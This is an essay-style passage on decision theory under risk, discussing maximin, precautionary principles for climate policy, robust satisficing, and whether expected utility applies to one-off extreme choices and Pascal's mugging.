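Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied with an example. Someone in New York has been offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago. To take the Chicago job they must fly there at once, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires them to take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much they would prefer Chicago. Harsanyi adds that, by the same rule, nobody could cross a street or get married.

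This is a decisive objection to using maximin everywhere, which Rawls doesn't propose. The traveller has good evidence that flying is safe and cares a lot about the better job, so only Rawls's condition about unacceptable outcomes holds.

Harsanyi argues more generally that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when its choice has the highest expected utility available or close to it. The fraction test shows how this could be true of Rawls's cases. If an agent cares little about gains above the guarantee and could hardly accept anything below it, the guarantee might have a utility of 0.99 on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. By taking it, the agent gives up at most 0.01 in expected utility, while gambling could lose up to 0.99. The agent can see that the guarantee is sensible without knowing the probabilities, and Rawls himself later gave only a minor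 role to his condition that they are unknown.

So Rawls and Harsanyi could agree about what to do when Rawls's conditions hold completely, but they disagree about whether choosing the principles of a society is such a case. Rawls thinks it is, because his principles protect basic liberties, while other principles might permit serfdom for the sake of greater total benefits. Harsanyi thinks people would care about much more than the minimum. He imagines one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Under Rawls's principle, the dose must go to the cancer patient, who would gain a few months, even though it would restore the other to normal health. Someone who might turn out to be either patient would surely care about the difference between a few months and a normal life.

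Rawls can answer that his principles are for the basic institutions of a society and not for dividing up one dose of a drug. He gives a similar answer to a difficulty he raises himself. One act pays 0 in the bad state and n in the good state, and another pays 1/n in the bad state and 1 in the good state. Maximin always picks the second, but Rawls admits that this becomes irrational as n grows. If the payoffs are utilities and n is 10, the first act has the higher expected utility whenever the chance of the good state is above 1/91. If n is 100, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 is enough. Rawls says that real institutions don't offer such choices. That may be true, but individuals sometimes face them, so his answer doesn't help someone who wants to use maximin in their own life.

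In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls separated his principle of fairness from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, and gave reasons for the principle that don't depend on the rule. We can therefore reject maximin as a way to choose between jobs and still think a just society should put its worst-off members first.

### Two percent of output

Policymakers often invoke a precautionary principle, under which we should act against serious threats to health or the environment even before scientists have fully established the causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the principle's appeal to past cases where people ignored early warnings and suffered avoidable damage. Critics call the principle vacuous or extreme because almost any activity might cause serious harm, and so might banning it.

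Gardiner (2004) proposes to avoid these objections by applying the principle only when Rawls's three conditions hold. He argues that climate change is plausibly such a case, because some of its possible outcomes are catastrophic and the probabilities of abrupt changes are unknown. He takes the cost of stabilising emissions to be about 2% of world output, and suggests that we care little about that amount compared with what we might lose. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that with a permanent 2% loss, Americans would have to wait until 2062 to reach the income projected for 2060.

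If these figures are roughly right, we may not need a special principle. Suppose that a catastrophe would halve output, that paying 2% of output would remove the risk completely, and that utility is linear in output. The utility of a guaranteed 98% is then 0.96 of the way from the worst outcome to the best, so we should pay if the chance of catastrophe is above 4%. If paying only reduces the risk, it must reduce it by about four percentage points. With a concave utility, an even smaller risk would justify the cost. Stefánsson cites Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman's 2015 estimate that the chance of a climate catastrophe is at least 10%. On that estimate, expected utility and precaution lead to the same policy, as long as the policy removes enough of the risk. Gardiner's principle makes a difference only if we can't tell whether the risk is above or below 4%.

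Restricting the principle in this way also excludes many of the cases in which its supporters want to use it. Gardiner developed his version in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), and *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies that his version doesn't capture our intuitions even about the central environmental cases. The 2009 paper recommends several precautionary practices, drawn from navigation, that can't be ranked from weak to strong.

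Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers an alternative that does conflict with expected utility. She argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should presume that they give as much weight to bad outcomes as a reasonable person could. Climate policy affects future people, whom we can't ask, so it should be very cautious. If we use her risk-weighted formula with r(p) = p², paying 2% of output is worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe is above about 2%, instead of the 4% that expected utility requires. It isn't worthwhile at a chance of one in a thousand, whereas maximin would have us pay however small the chance. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends precaution and Rawls's principle on similar grounds, and argues that risk aversion supports both better than ambiguity aversion does.

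Buchak's argument is about what we may do to other people, so it gives an agent no reason to be cautious with its own goals. How it applies is also less clear when caution itself harms the people we are choosing for. For example, a catastrophe would harm future people, but limiting growth too much to prevent one would make them poorer.

Regulators often do the opposite and ignore any risk below some cutoff. This saves time, but Stefánsson points out that many negligible risks can add up to a serious one. If a regulator with a one-in-a-million cutoff approves 10,000 chemicals whose risks of disaster are independent and just below the cutoff, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 1%.

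Stefánsson suggests that the right response depends on how much we know about the probabilities. Expected utility is a natural choice when they are known, as they nearly are for asteroid impacts. If we know only a range of probabilities, we might use the lowest expected utility over that range, or a compromise between the lowest and the highest. If we know only that a catastrophe is possible, maximin is one option, but we might do better to postpone the decision or choose something we can later reverse. That seems right to me, because keeping its options open may give an agent some protection without committing it to guard against the worst case forever.

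### Distrusting the estimate

Sometimes an agent has a probability but doubts the model behind it. Gardiner gives the example of economic forecasts that discount future losses at a fixed yearly rate. Real estate in Denmark was worth about $238 billion. At a rate of 5%, losing all of it in 500 years would count as a loss of $6 today. Anyone who compares expected costs with such a model should worry more about the discount rate than the arithmetic.

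An expected-utility maximiser can allow for this kind of doubt. Suppose a sure outcome has a utility of 0.8, on a scale where the worst outcome has 0 and the best has 1, and the agent's model gives a gamble between those two a 90% chance of success. If there is a 15% chance that the model is wrong, and the gamble would then certainly fail, its overall chance of success is 0.85 × 0.9, or about 77%, so the agent should take the guarantee. But if the gamble would still succeed half the time when the model is wrong, its overall chance is 84%, and the agent should gamble. So distrusting a model doesn't automatically favour the guarantee, which may depend on a doubtful model too. Gardiner complains that some sceptics hold climate models to very strict standards while trusting economic models that are at least as uncertain.

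Barry Schwartz, Yakov Ben-Haim and Cliff Dacso recommended a different approach, robust satisficing, in *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2011). It means deciding what result would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of errors in our estimates. For example, suppose a charity has two plans for a vaccination campaign. Plan X will reach 10,000 people if supplies arrive on time, but 2,000 fewer for each month of delay. Plan Y will reach 7,000, but only 500 fewer for each month. If the charity needs to reach 4,000 people, plan X can tolerate a delay of three months and plan Y a delay of six, so it should choose plan Y. If it needs to reach 9,000, only plan X can succeed.

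If reaching 4,000 people is all that matters, plan Y's expected utility is at least as high as plan X's, however likely delays are, because plan Y succeeds whenever plan X does. If every further vaccination also matters, the charity may do better with plan X, which reaches more people whenever the delay is shorter than two months.

The method is harder to apply when the plans can fail for different reasons. If plan X can tolerate three months' delay and plan Y can tolerate losing a third of its nurses, neither is obviously more robust. To compare them, we have to judge which problem is more likely, and this requires the probabilities we were trying to avoid.

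### Extreme choices that come only once

In all these cases except Buchak's, expected utility seems able to explain a reasonable preference for the guarantee. Armstrong (2009), in *In conclusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks a real exception remains for extreme events that an agent will face only once. He argues that an agent that cares about the spread of its results as well as their average should still maximise expected utility in nearly all its decisions, because otherwise it may be vulnerable to money pumps, and because the risks of many decisions largely cancel out when it considers them together. Neither reason applies to a single extreme event. There, he thinks expected utility is "just another choice", and he would rather penalise gambles with enormous standard deviations.

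Carlsmith agrees that the long-run argument fails for single choices, but he accepts expected utility for other reasons. He adds that repetition doesn't always help. Suppose a gamble saves a thousand people only if seven particular digits of pi are all odd. Someone who doesn't know the digits could take this gamble repeatedly and never save anyone. Armstrong's exception should therefore include series of choices that all depend on the same unknown fact.

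However, his remedy can lead an agent to reject an act that is never worse than the alternative and might be much better. Suppose an agent subtracts a fifth of the standard deviation from an act's expected utility. It values a guaranteed utility of 4 at 4. Another act gives 4 plus a 1% chance of a further 1,000, so its expected utility is 14 and its standard deviation is about 99.5. The agent values this act at about −6 and therefore takes the guaranteed 4. Buchak's formula doesn't have this problem.

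Armstrong's example was a small charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the expected utility of its budget rose much faster than the budget itself, but he would have been disappointed if it had spent all its income on lottery tickets. Commenters on the post doubted that this conflicted with expected utility. One questioned whether larger budgets brought increasing returns. Another, writing as Pavitra, suggested that the charity probably had a more likely way to raise enough money than winning a lottery. Armstrong objected that this was reasoning about the most likely outcome, not about expected utility. A third, cousin_it, answered that the two give the same answer if the charity either raises enough to succeed or fails completely. This is von Neumann's case of two consequences, and Armstrong conceded only that the argument would work if there really were just two.

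The commenter wedrifid then pointed out that if too little money means total failure, the charity's best gamble might be fraud, which usually pays well and occasionally ends in disaster. He thought people need fixed ethical rules to protect them from such calculations. Pavitra replied that the calculation should include the chance of having reasoned badly. Wedrifid answered that if he could estimate that chance reliably, he wouldn't need the rules. This seems to me the better argument for a guarantee, because someone who has talked himself into fraud is unlikely to judge his own reliability well. A fixed rule can then have a higher expected utility than calculating case by case, even if the calculation occasionally gives a better answer.

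Armstrong also mentions Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a small payment and promises an astronomically large reward. Savage's postulates imply that utility has an upper limit. Without one, some promise would always be large enough to outweigh its improbability. Suppose that, in utility, keeping the money is one millionth of the way from losing it for nothing to receiving the best possible reward. The agent should then refuse whenever the chance that the stranger will deliver is below one in a million, whatever he promises. A limit on utility doesn't settle less extreme cases, such as a 1% chance of saving a thousand people, where the probability is too large to dismiss and the choice won't be repeated.
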